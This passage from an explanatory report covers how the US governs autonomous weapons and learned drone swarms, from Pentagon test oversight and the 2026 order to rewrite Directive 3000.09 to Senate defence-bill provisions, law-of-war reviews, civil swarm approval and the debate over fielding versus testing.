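The main independent check inside the Pentagon is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Under the directive, it oversees standards for realistic tests and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met them. It approves operational test plans for major acquisition programmes and for others that officials have placed under its oversight. A swarm of cheap drones may cost too little to be a major programme, in which case the office would approve its test plan only if officials had placed the swarm under its oversight.

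The office has also lost resources. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 people. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A smaller office can still hold a few weapons to a high standard, but learned teams may need new tests after every retraining, and the number of tests could overwhelm it.

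### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

The memorandum requires the new directive to fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not give the directive's contents. The same policy also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. That is a demanding standard for a team of learned agents, because their behavior is least predictable in situations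 they were not trained on.

The memorandum also requires that suppliers be unable to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This could stop a supplier from quietly replacing a tested policy with an untested one, but it could also delay an urgent repair if the supplier discovers that its drones endanger allied troops.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with new training methods. But a weapon can take longer than a year to develop, so the rules may change between its first and second approvals. Its developers would then have to check whether their old evidence still counts.

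A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update that weakened safeguards could cause friendly fire and harm allied forces and civilians in host countries. He added that an adversary could deliberately trigger such an incident so that the US would lose access to bases or airspace. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and whether its autonomous-warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

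In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. This is a limited safeguard against joint side effects, because an operator who approves a launch may have no way of knowing how the drones will coordinate afterwards. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But the military has a stronger reason to want weapons that hit their targets than to notice when those weapons delay someone else's ambulance.

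### The Senate's attempt to put the rules into law

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it on its own. The draft would also set criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let operators supervise and stop them, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies.

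The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be more valuable for learned teams than the test criteria, because near misses are much more common than deaths. If it recorded team size, policy version and the positions of allied forces, analysts could detect a pattern across units that each had only one case. The repository would help less if crews reported only weapons that missed their targets.

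Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the proposals in Congress still leave important gaps in protecting civilians. The draft bill takes its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", from the directive, and NOTUS reports that the bill does not specify what such judgement would involve.

It is unclear whether these provisions have survived. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement gives no details of the rules on autonomous weapons. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day.

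The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no heading for an incident repository. It does have a "test and evaluation repository", but this belongs to the centre that manages test facilities and is probably not an incident repository. The Senate's provisions could still be in another part of the bill.

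### The law of war

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. States review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results. The US has not ratified the protocol, but under Directive 3000.09 the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates a legal review of weapons submitted for senior approval.

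A reviewer has to consider three duties that apply to every attack. Each suggests something that a tester could measure:

| Duty | What it requires | A useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects | How often the team attacks civilian stand-ins |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Civilian harm expected from the whole team's attack |
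| Precaution | Take feasible steps to check targets and reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Time from the order to cancel until the last drone stops |

Tests can estimate the expected civilian harm, but a commander has to judge whether it is excessive, because the law provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The commander must also estimate the harm from the team as a whole. If two drones destroy vehicles at opposite ends of a street, neither strike alone may seem dangerous to the residents, but the burning vehicles could trap them.

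The duty to cancel an attack is hard to meet for any team of drones that cuts its communication links beforehand. If a school bus stops beside the target after the drones have lost contact, the operator can't call them back. The drones must detect the change and cancel the attack themselves, and testers should check that they do, even when finishing it would earn a higher shared reward.

These duties protect civilians, including the crews of neutral merchant ships, but not allied soldiers. A state can meet all three and still kill an ally's troops by mistake. An Article 36 review might never cover whether the team can share airspace with an ally. Allied forces therefore depend for protection mainly on policies such as Directive 3000.09, rules of engagement and agreements between the countries involved.

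No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. States have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023, they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in 2026. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban because of ethical concerns.

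### Civil approval of drone swarms

US aviation rules for small drones don't allow one pilot to fly more than one at a time. The operator of a 500-drone show therefore needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration and has to justify it. The agency may grant the waiver if it finds that the operator can fly safely under the waiver's conditions.

In the European Union, an operator whose flight falls outside the limits for low-risk drones must submit a risk assessment to a national authority and wait for its authorisation. Regulation 2019/947 requires the assessment to consider how far the flight could endanger third parties or property on the ground. The operator must also propose ways of reducing the risk and show how reliable they are, which makes the submission close to an assurance case.

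Both systems suit drones with preset flight paths, because an authority can compare the planned paths with the position of the audience. Drones that follow a learned policy have no fixed paths to inspect. The operator could instead seek approval for a boundary that the drones can't cross, enforced by a separately checked guard. This would protect people outside the boundary, whatever the policy does inside it.

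Approval also covers only the operation that the authority reviewed. The accident at the Orlando drone show followed mistakes in setting up the drones, so a careful review of the plan could not have prevented it. An authority can reduce this risk by requiring a check just before take-off that the loaded software and boundary match the approved ones.

### Field early, test first or don't field at all?

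The White House memorandum favours rapid deployment, on the grounds that rivals are developing their own autonomous systems and that bureaucracy has slowed the US down. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to address an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new policy can be outdated within six months.

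There is a good safety case for learning from use because some problems, such as the honking of Waymo's cars, appear only in service. But this works only if someone records the harm. Suppose a swarm endangers allied troops once in 500 missions on average. It has about a 55% chance of completing a 300-mission test without doing so. If the military records every incident in service, it can stop after the first. If it records only one in four, it should expect about four incidents by the time it learns of one. A strike on an allied unit also does permanent harm, unlike honking that continues until engineers fix it.

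Gallego's letter and the Senate committee's draft support rigorous testing before fielding. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, similarly calls for robust safeguards in the defence bill. The Patriot shootings are strong evidence for this position, but they also show that testing alone is not enough, because the developers did not fully fix a problem that tests had already revealed. An independent tester needs the power to delay fielding, or at least a guarantee that the officials who approve the weapon must answer the findings in writing.

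Others hold that testing can never be adequate for some autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Human Rights Watch reports that dozens of countries are interested in a treaty banning some autonomous weapons. Many supporters of a ban also object on principle to machines deciding whom to kill, and better tests would not resolve that objection.

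Representative trials can understate the danger when an enemy can choose the conditions. Suppose a certain radio signal makes a team attack its allies half the time, and the signal occurs by chance in 1 of 1,000 missions. Representative trials would correctly estimate the danger from chance signals at 1 in 2,000 missions. But an enemy who discovered the signal could send it on every mission and raise the rate to 1 in 2. Adversarial tests might find the signal first, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

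Whether a weapon can be tested adequately depends on how the military intends to use it. A drone team that defends an isolated base for ten minutes, inside an enforced boundary and with no friendly aircraft nearby, faces a limited range of conditions. If the same team, running the same policy, searches a city for a week without a communication link, the conditions are too varied for any practical number of trials to cover, and nobody can stop it when something unexpected happens. The case for refusing approval is much stronger for the second use.
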